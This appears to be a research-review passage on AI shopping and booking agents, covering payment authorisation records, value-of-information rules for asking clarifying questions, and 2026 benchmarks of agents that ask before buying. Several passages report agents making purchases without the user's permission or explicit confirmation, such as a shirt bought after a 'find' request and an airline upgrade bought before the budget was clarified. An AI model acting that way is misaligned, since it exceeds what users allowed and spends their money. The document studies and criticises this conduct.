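Several of these arrangements depend on a record of what the customer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, sets technical rules for creating such records, called mandates. The version Google announced in September 2025 has three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate records what the user wants and any limits the user sets, a cart mandate records the exact items and price, and a payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. Digital signatures let the other companies check who approved a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since.

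Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, illustrates the need for records that connect a charge to the user's instruction with an agent that buys a $30 shirt after its user told it only to find one. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The shop may have relied on general access that the user gave the agent weeks earlier.

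Luitel proposes that the agent company turn each request into limits, such as "no purchase", and have the user approve them. The shop would then check those limits before taking payment, a check that would have blocked the purchase. AP2 does part of this. It can show which limits the user approved and what information each company received, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require many agents to keep records of their actions, but wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records to one another's.

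A complete and genuine record would not settle every dispute. Suppose the agent turns the traveller's hotel request into limits for the conference in Chicago on 13 November. She approves them, and a signed record preserves both her words and the limits.

| What she wrote | What she signed | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "next Friday" | Check-in on 13 November | Whether she needed a room the night before |
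| Nothing about nights | One night | Whether the conference lasts longer |
| "me" | Two adults | Whether she noticed the second adult |
| "cheap" | At most $150 | Whether she would have paid $160 to be closer |

The signature proves that she approved a check-in on 13 November and that nobody changed the date afterwards, but not that she meant to arrive after the conference had started. Mastercard, which has a commercial interest in the problem, also acknowledges that a payment can be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended.

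Luitel suggests keeping the original words so that investigators can compare them with the limits. The comparison would show that "me" doesn't support a second adult. It wouldn't settle the date, because her words fit a check-in on either Thursday or Friday. Under section 2.02, the answer would depend on what else the agent had notice of, such as a calendar entry for her talk at nine on Friday morning. Without the calendar, the record wouldn't show whether the agent's reading was reasonable.

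The record would be more useful if it also marked the agent's guesses, for example "Two adults (assumed)". If the traveller approved a marked guess, the company could argue more convincingly that she had accepted it than if it had been one of twenty unmarked lines.

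## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A court may expect an agent to ask about an obvious ambiguity if there is time. But a booking usually leaves several details open, and few travellers want a question about each one. One way to decide which questions to ask is to compare what an answer would probably save the traveller with the trouble of giving it.

### Four choices at a gap

Suppose the agent has chosen Friday 13 November as the check-in date for the Chicago conference, but suspects the traveller needs to arrive the night before. It has four choices.

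| Choice | What the agent does | What it may cost the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks which night she needs and waits for a reply | The effort of answering, and the room if it sells out first |
| Proceed silently | Books Friday night without mentioning the doubt | A room for the wrong night, which she may discover too late |
| State the assumption | Tells her it has assumed Friday night, while she can still object | The effort of reading, and the wrong night if she doesn't read it |
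| Take a reversible step | Places a hold or books a refundable room | A higher rate, or the effort of cancelling |

The agent can combine these. For example, the main use of a hold is to give the agent time to ask. If there is a 20% chance that the room will sell out before the traveller replies, and the next best room costs $40 more, waiting costs her $8 on average. A free hold removes that cost. A refundable rate also secures the room while the agent asks, and is worth choosing for this purpose if it costs less than $8 extra.

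### Expected regret and the value of information

Regret is the amount by which an action falls short of the best action for what the principal really wants. The agent doesn't know what she wants, so it has to average over the possibilities. Let P(θ) be the probability that she wants θ, and let U(θ, *a*) be the value to her of action *a* if she does. The expected regret of *a* is

$$\text{ExpRegret}(a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\Big[\max_{a'} U(\theta,a') - U(\theta,a)\Big]$$

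The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*, it is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,\max_{a} \text{EU}(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_{a} \text{EU}(a)$$

Here EU(*a*) is the average value of an action given what the agent believes now, and EU(*a* | *y*) is its average value after the answer *y*. The agent should ask when the value of information is greater than the cost of the question. If the answer is certain to reveal what she wants, the value of information equals the expected regret of the agent's current best action. The value of information is zero if the agent would book the same room whatever she replied.

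Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance it has the wrong date for a room, and answering a question would take $2 worth of the traveller's time and attention. A wrong date wastes $180 if the room is non-refundable, but only $5 worth of her effort to rebook if it is refundable.

| | Non-refundable room | Refundable room |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the date is wrong | $180 | $5 |
| Expected loss without asking | $54 | $1.50 |
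| Expected gain from a $2 question | $52 | −$0.50 |
| Chance of error at which asking breaks even | 1.1% | 40% |

The agent should therefore ask about the non-refundable room but not the refundable one. Asking about the non-refundable room is still worthwhile if the traveller names the wrong night one time in ten. The expected loss after asking is then $18, which gives an expected saving of $36 instead of $54.

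The second result is more fragile because it assumes she notices a wrong date before free cancellation ends. If there is even a 1% chance that she doesn't and has to pay the full $180, the expected loss rises to just over $2 and the question is worth asking. Even with a refundable rate, then, the agent can skip the question only if it reports the date clearly enough that she is almost certain to catch a mistake.

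### How people decide

People seem to make a similar trade-off without explicitly calculating it. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (2026).

In the first, 125 people read scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The scenarios varied in whether the bar had four drinks or eight, and in whether the customer was almost certain to want one kind or equally likely to want either.

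When there were eight drinks, participants asked a clarifying question more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When there were four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and unsure participants were more likely to list all the drinks instead.

Expected regret explains this pattern. On a scale where the ideal answer is worth 1, the fitted model subtracts a penalty of 0.11 for listing four drinks. The bartender can always list all four, so regret stays at 0.11 whether or not the customer's taste is clear. With eight drinks, the penalty for the full list is 0.32, and regret rises from 0.17 to 0.32 as the customer's taste becomes less clear. The model also fitted people's choices better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the penalty.

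For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. In one scenario, participants imagined a friend in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets saying, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open a particular cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. Other scenarios involved worse mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

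When mistakes had worse consequences, people were somewhat more inclined to ask and less inclined to act. Uncertainty had a larger effect. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points between no uncertainty and some, then stayed the same when uncertainty increased further. Ratings for acting directly fell at both steps, by about 26 points and then 8. Part of the second fall may have occurred only because people with three cabinets to choose from spread their ratings more thinly.

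The evidence is mixed on whether people ask more as they become less certain. In the bar, people asked more when they were less certain, but in the kitchen the increase levelled off. The comparison in the bar was between near-certainty and an even chance, however, so both results could be explained by people starting to ask once their doubt passes some threshold. Tsvilodub and colleagues favour a soft threshold.

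Neither experiment varied the burden of asking, which is half of the trade-off. The researchers also point out that there is no obvious way to measure a long-winded answer and a broken door on the same scale. A shopping agent has the same problem when it weighs $180 against a moment of someone's attention.

### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned the theory into a procedure called REVOIR, which a language model can follow without extra training. For the hotel, it would work roughly like this:

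1. The model proposes several things the traveller might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It might give 70% to a Friday check-in and 30% to Thursday.
2. It drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a traveller with each of those intentions would give.
3. It updates its probabilities after each simulated answer, works out what it would then do, and estimates how well that would suit her.
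4. It subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question, then compares the best question with acting at once. It asks only if the question comes out ahead.

After the user actually answers, the model repeats the steps. It looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly for the follow-up questions it makes possible.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a set of simulated household tasks. An agent might have to make an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk and likes drinks served first, but mentions neither unless asked. The score is the percentage of such preferences the agent satisfies. These are the results for users whose preferences were new to the agents.

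| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Agent trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR, which estimated the probability of each preference separately, did about as well as the agent that always asked, with a tenth of the questions. A version that weighed whole sets of preferences satisfied 33.0% of preferences without examples, slightly fewer than the ordinary agent. How the agent represents its beliefs therefore matters as much as its rule for asking.

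A language model simulated the users in every test, and real shoppers may be less predictable. In a separate test on factual questions, REVOIR kept its advantage when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the clarifying questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess".

### Why certainty is the wrong target

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a mistake would cost, as well as on how unsure the agent is. Suppose an agent has no idea whether the traveller prefers a bath or a shower, and is 98% sure of the date of a non-refundable $180 room. If it followed the simpler rule of asking until it is sure enough, it would ask about the bath. But the 2% chance of a wrong date costs $3.60 on average, which justifies a $2 question, while most travellers would hardly notice whether they got a bath or a shower.

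Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a certainty rule of this kind in the test on factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several remakes. With a small Llama model, the certainty rule asked 3.9 questions on average and scored 0.522 out of 1, while REVOIR, on its tightest budget, asked 1.9 and scored 0.537. An ordinary reasoning agent scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, so REVOIR's main advantage was asking fewer questions.

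The difference grew when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. The certainty rule then led to 9.9 questions and two corrections per conversation, compared with one question and 1.25 corrections for REVOIR. REVOIR considers that acting and being corrected may settle the matter as well as a question would. This supports stating an assumption when a mistake is easy to fix, but not when making a non-refundable payment, because a correction would come too late.

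Ordinary reasoning agents using GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once their reasoning effort went above "low", and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spend the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on deciding whether to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several readings in one answer, for instance by naming the Santas from four versions of the film. A booking agent can likewise list hotels that fit different readings, but it can't sensibly book them all. These results come from question answering rather than from shopping or ADAPT, so they show only that more reasoning doesn't automatically lead to more questions.

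*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) tested the same principle on tasks closer to shopping. In one, an agent saw a traveller's five past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. In another, it had to buy a product from a request the researchers had shortened, for example from "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "buy a t-shirt". The paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

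A confidence threshold could do nearly as well, but only if someone retuned it for each task and each burden of asking. In the hotel example, asking about the non-refundable room is worthwhile until the agent is 98.9% sure of the date, while asking about the refundable room stops being worthwhile at 60%. A single threshold of 90% would be too low for the non-refundable room and too high for the refundable one.

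### Bad probabilities and unnoticed gaps

These calculations all depend on the agent's probabilities, and language models can be badly calibrated, meaning they are wrong more or less often than their probabilities imply. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases.

For the $180 room, many errors in the agent's probability estimate don't affect whether it should ask. If the agent thinks the date is 30% likely to be wrong and the true figure is 5%, asking is still right. Overconfidence is dangerous when the agent is nearly certain. An agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 1% when it is really 30% will skip a $2 question and expose the traveller to an expected loss of $54. A developer could check for this by recording how often dates that the agent rated 99% certain turned out to be wrong.

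The estimates can also overstate the value of questions. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues' method beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties for asking a question but lost to it at the two highest. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

A more basic objection is that an agent can't calculate the value of a question about a gap it hasn't noticed. REVOIR weighs only the intentions that its own model proposes. If they all assume a Friday check-in, asking about the date appears to have no value. The factual test doesn't address this problem because all its questions were deliberately ambiguous. The problem is probably common, since the deep-research agents that Wen and colleagues studied usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

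A checklist would help with bookings. Before paying, the agent would write down the probability that each of the dates, nights, guests and refund terms is correct, so it would at least have to consider whether each could be wrong. The checklist won't reveal that the traveller's employer pays only up to $180 unless a developer thought to include spending rules.

### One person's attention

The $2 cost of a question can change with its timing. It might be 50 cents while the traveller is planning her trip and $20 if the message wakes her at three in the morning. Asking about the refundable room is worthwhile at 50 cents, and asking about the non-refundable one is worthwhile even at $20. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes, and that people take time to recover from a badly timed one. If the room is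 unlikely to sell out overnight, the agent should wait until morning to ask.

A traveller may also have several agents working at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who oversees several tasks and is available only some of the time. They assign separate penalties to notifying her, to her answering and to each task's waiting. An agent can also search existing records for the answer or work on other parts of its task.

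According to the paper, an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. If it needs a traveller's check-in date and still has flights to compare, it can ask her at once and compare flights while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may be better off checking her calendar first. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. Adding one unit of other work makes it best to ask first, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks fewer questions is therefore not always better. An agent that asks early can also keep looking, and withdraw the question if it finds the date in her calendar.

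Each question also delays the others. If the person is available half the time and two agents can't continue without her, the second agent waits two extra periods on average. An agent that considers only its own task ignores this delay and tends to ask too often. In simulations, a rule that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the agents know the relevant probabilities and that the person always answers correctly. But someone facing her twentieth question of the day may just tap "yes", which makes asking her less useful.

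### Permission and the sum

Suppose Operator had been 95% sure that Fowler, who had asked it to find eggs, would be happy for it to buy them. The expected loss from an unwanted $31.43 order would have been $1.57, less than the $2 cost of asking a question. By that calculation alone, Operator should have bought the eggs without asking. But Fowler hadn't given it permission to buy anything, even if he would probably have approved.

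*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, treats permission as a hard constraint that no expected benefit can outweigh. The agent keeps a record of what the user has allowed and changes it only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws permission. If the agent doesn't know whether it may act, it may ask but not act. It uses the value of information only to help choose among the actions the user has allowed.

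An agent may be unsure whether it has permission, as when it is told to "book a table" and finds a restaurant that requires $200 upfront. Under this constraint, the agent asks the user, even when the expected gains and losses favour paying.

Tang and colleagues add a second constraint, which applies to actions with more than a small chance of a severe loss. Expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 the same as a certain loss of $50. A traveller who can spare $50 but not $5,000 would want the agent to ask before taking that chance, even if the expected loss seemed acceptable.

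## How well current agents ask before they buy

Several tests published in 2026 measured whether agents ask when they should. Some agents bought before finding out what the shopper needed, while others asked questions that yielded no new information. The shoppers were mostly simulated, and the results don't show how agents handle a complete purchase with real money.

### Visa's shopping test

Visa launched its Agentic Commerce Benchmark in November 2026. It tested 22 models from 12 AI developers on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each, for a total of 990 runs. In one task, a customer wants a new television. She mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership she holds with a supplier, but the model has to learn through conversation about her budget and her needs for gaming, format compatibility and HDR10+, a high-contrast video format used in the family's videos.

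To pass, a model must uncover every requirement and then buy the right product, or buy nothing if no product fits. A model that assumes a requirement instead of uncovering it fails, even if the assumption is correct and it picks the right television.

The models passed 57.2% of their runs. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Of the failed runs, 54% ended in a purchase, so the models bought something without sufficient grounds in about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer, because the figure includes runs in which the model hadn't found out all her requirements.

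Models passed 57.2% of individual attempts, but they passed all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time. That is higher than the 19% or so expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, but lower than the 57.2% expected if each model always passed or always failed a given task. One success is therefore some evidence that an agent can handle a request, but not a good reason to stop checking its work.

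The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The scoring guarantees part of this gap, since a model that misses a single requirement fails the run no matter what it buys, so the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that good questions lead to good purchases. The five models that were most expensive to run passed 67.1% of their runs, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

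A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, gives slightly lower figures: 56.6% of runs passed, 33% of tasks passed three times, and 53% of failures ended in a purchase. The overall pass rates differ by about six runs out of 990, which doesn't affect the conclusions.

Visa has a commercial interest in the problem. In its announcement, it gives no scores for named models and refers readers to a white paper for details. The benchmark also stops before checkout, though Visa plans to add payment and order placement.

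### When the shopper has no answer yet

The customers in Visa's test have fixed requirements, which the model only has to draw out. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that real shoppers often haven't formed their preferences yet. Suppose an agent asks a first-time hiker how deep she wants the lugs (the ridges on the sole) on her boots. She has never heard of lugs and doesn't know that their depth affects which terrain she can walk on safely.

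An agent's question can only draw out preferences the shopper already has. If it asks how deep the lugs on her boots should be, she has to know what lugs do before she can prefer deep or shallow ones. If she answers "I don't know", the agent is no closer to choosing a pair. If she names a depth to be helpful, the agent may treat the invented number as a requirement, as it might with an invented price limit.

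Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from economics to describe what a shopper needs before she can state a preference.

| Kind of feature | Example | What helps her decide |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | A question is enough |
| Experience | Sequins on a jumper | Seeing examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation of the difference |

In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. Each person saw questions about ten features and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature could be easy for one person and hard for another, so a developer can't write one fixed list of questions to ask. The study didn't test whether people would have been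 happier with the sweaters they described, and some may have written an answer only because they were prompted to.

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly, but starts with only a few of the preferences that would identify it. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, search the catalogue and recommend five items. The shopper then chooses one using only the preferences formed by that point, and the agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

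Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it worked with a shopper who was still forming them. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. No model scored above 56% in any of the three catalogues.

The agents asked many questions. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine, but a fifth of its questions were requests to confirm things shoppers had already said. It also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. All the models showed examples but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. None explained technical features without being asked.

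COSHOP can't show that questions fail to bring out unformed preferences, because its simulated shoppers are designed to behave that way. The evidence that real shoppers do comes from the 25 people and from earlier consumer research. The scoring is also harsh, because an agent gets no credit if the shopper buys a different sweater from the one in the data, even though the shopper may be just as pleased with it. The software that identified which features a question referred to was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have had no effect.

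### Asking everyone the same questions

An agent that works for one person for months can learn whether it is safe to fill in the details missing from her short instructions with the usual assumptions. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using a block-building game called Build What I Mean. A speaker might tell the model to stack three blue blocks and then to stack two blocks beside them. The natural guess is that the second stack is blue too.

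In the game, two speakers each give eight complete instructions and 12 that leave out a colour or number. The natural guess about the missing detail is always right for Pragmatic Pia, but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases for Literal Lisa. The model gains 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It can ask a question, but loses 5 points for doing so. After each turn it sees what the speaker wanted, so it can learn which speaker to trust.

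Under these rules, asking scores better on average than guessing whenever the guess has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Given enough information about both speakers, a model would score best by asking Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never asking Pia. The table compares that strategy with the models' results, using points calculated from the scoring rules and the reported averages.

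| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both speakers | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Asks about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Always makes the natural guess | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.1 but finished with fewer points because it lost almost 60 points by asking Pia unnecessary questions. All three models scored less than a builder that always made the natural guess, so they had problems besides poor questioning. Gemini built some structures incorrectly even when it had the missing details. The averages appear to come from only four sessions per model, so small differences between models mean little.

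In a separate experiment, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. GPT-5.1's confidence on incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia. It evidently detected the difference between the speakers, yet it never asked Lisa a question when it could. A shopping agent might likewise report low confidence in a date and book it anyway, unless its developer requires it to ask when its confidence rating is low.

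People adjusted more than the models did. The 40 participants who asked at least one question, half the sample, asked questions in 37.1% of turns with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though nobody answered them. But asking took only the effort of typing, so the comparison with the models isn't exact.

### Questions in shops and on flights

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five models in WebShop, a simulated online store. He removed details such as colour and material from half of the requests, leaving little more than the type of product and a price limit. If the agent asked for clarification of a shortened request, it received the full original.

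With an ordinary prompt that also asked for a confidence rating, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 8.5% of the incomplete requests. Matsnev then had each model separately rate how much the request left open and ask for clarification when the rating reached a threshold. This raised the share to only 10.5% for GPT-5.1, but from 30.0% to 82.9% for GLM-4.7. Only about a quarter of the requests GPT-5.1 asked about had missing details. In a similar test with household tasks, it asked about nearly half of the incomplete requests and was usually right to ask. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that asks sensible questions about household tasks will also do so when shopping.

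With the extra rating, average task success across five models and five benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete that they neglected the task. The effect varied by model. On the modified WebShop tasks, GPT-5.1's success fell from 24.5% to 13.6%, while GLM-4.7's rose from 11.2% to 19.0%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. A simulated customer might want to exchange a pair of trainers or upgrade a flight. The researchers added a second model, the clarifier, which looked at the result of each action and decided whether to ask the customer a question.

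In one test, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask. Success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. A limit of two questions brought no improvement, and success rose steadily between limits of 6 and 16. The researchers suggest that too many questions fill the conversation with repetition and distract the agent.

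A limit of 16 questions is "moderate" only for a simulated customer who never loses patience. Few people would answer that many to exchange a pair of shoes. The best limit for real shoppers is probably lower, since the test measured how questions affected the agent's success but not the burden on the customer.

The content of the questions also mattered. The team trained a small clarifier by rewarding questions whose answers made the customer's true goal easier to predict. When a customer wanted to exchange black trainers for grey ones, they rewarded it for asking how he wanted to pay and slightly penalised it for asking whether he still wanted the grey pair. Across five agents, the trained clarifier asked an average of 1.2 questions per task and raised the success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained clarifier asked 2.6 and lowered the rate to 23.0%.

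These agents were weak, so the test is limited evidence about the best products of late 2026. The agent in the test of question limits succeeded only 18% of the time even when the customer gave every detail at the start, so most of its failures had causes other than missing details. The trained clarifier helped some stronger agents more. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, improved from 33.3% to 39.7% with an average of less than one question per task.

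One of the airline cases shows why the timing of a question matters. A customer wanted a better cabin for "up to $600", which could have been the limit for the upgrade or for the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked about the budget. The cost turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's policy by acting without the customer's explicit confirmation.

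### Approval screens

If agents don't yet reliably ask, a product can make them stop before every payment. Visa's live agent purchases in Europe require the shopper to authenticate with a passkey, a credential stored on her device. According to The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe*, Visa links each transaction to a verified user and that user's specific instruction. These checks protect well against a purchase by someone else, but they don't show whether the shopper read the order. An approval step also doesn't help if a purchase can bypass it, as seems to have happened with Benning's swimsuit.

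The best available evidence on whether people read before they approve a purchase comes from people shopping for themselves. In the DECEPTICON tests, people fell for hidden extras about half the time, though the websites were unusually deceptive. But many StubHub buyers did react to a fee added late in the purchase. People may therefore be more likely to catch a surprising price on an approval screen than a wrong date or an extra guest.

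Even if checking an approval screen took no effort, the screen would work as well as a $2 question for the non-refundable $180 room with a doubtful date only if the traveller noticed a wrong date at least 96% of the time. Someone who approves several orders a day is unlikely to be that careful.

### Summaries, holds and saved preferences

A summary that lists the agent's assumptions gives the shopper something specific to check. COSHOP offers indirect evidence that the content of such a summary matters. GPT-5.2 included the right item among its five recommendations for 65 of the 100 clothing shoppers, but only 56 picked it. Some of the agents' reports left out or misstated features, and others went to shoppers who hadn't yet formed the preferences they needed to choose. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the reports with complete descriptions, shoppers chose correctly much more often with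 one model and slightly more often with two others.

Unlike a simulated shopper, however, a person wouldn't read every line when faced with dozens of features for each of five sweaters. COSHOP also tested product descriptions rather than lists of assumptions, so it can't show how well a short list of the guesses that would matter most if wrong would work.

There is even less evidence for refundable holds. Visa's benchmark ends before checkout and COSHOP ends when the shopper picks an item, so neither could measure whether agents use holds sensibly. The argument for holds is that cancelling them costs little. If the airline had let the agent hold the better cabin for an hour, it could have asked about the $600 afterwards without harm. But a hold helps only if the customer sees the question before the hold expires.

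Saved preferences can remove the need for a question, but an agent has to know which ones apply. When Saracay and colleagues gave two models access to each shopper's past purchases or ratings, both scored lower in all three catalogues. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate with clothes fell from 42% to 34%. Some of these drops could be due to chance. The result is most relevant to new purchases, where a coat bought last year is a poor guide to which shoes the shopper wants now. It doesn't show that an agent should forget which coffee someone buys every month or ignore an explicit note such as "always book refundable rooms".

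The agent also has to remember whose preferences it has saved. In the confidence experiment with the blocks, Gemini guessed more erratically after Lisa's instructions misled it, and didn't fully recover when Pia took over. If a household shares an account, one person's corrections could make the agent worse at understanding another's ordinary requests.
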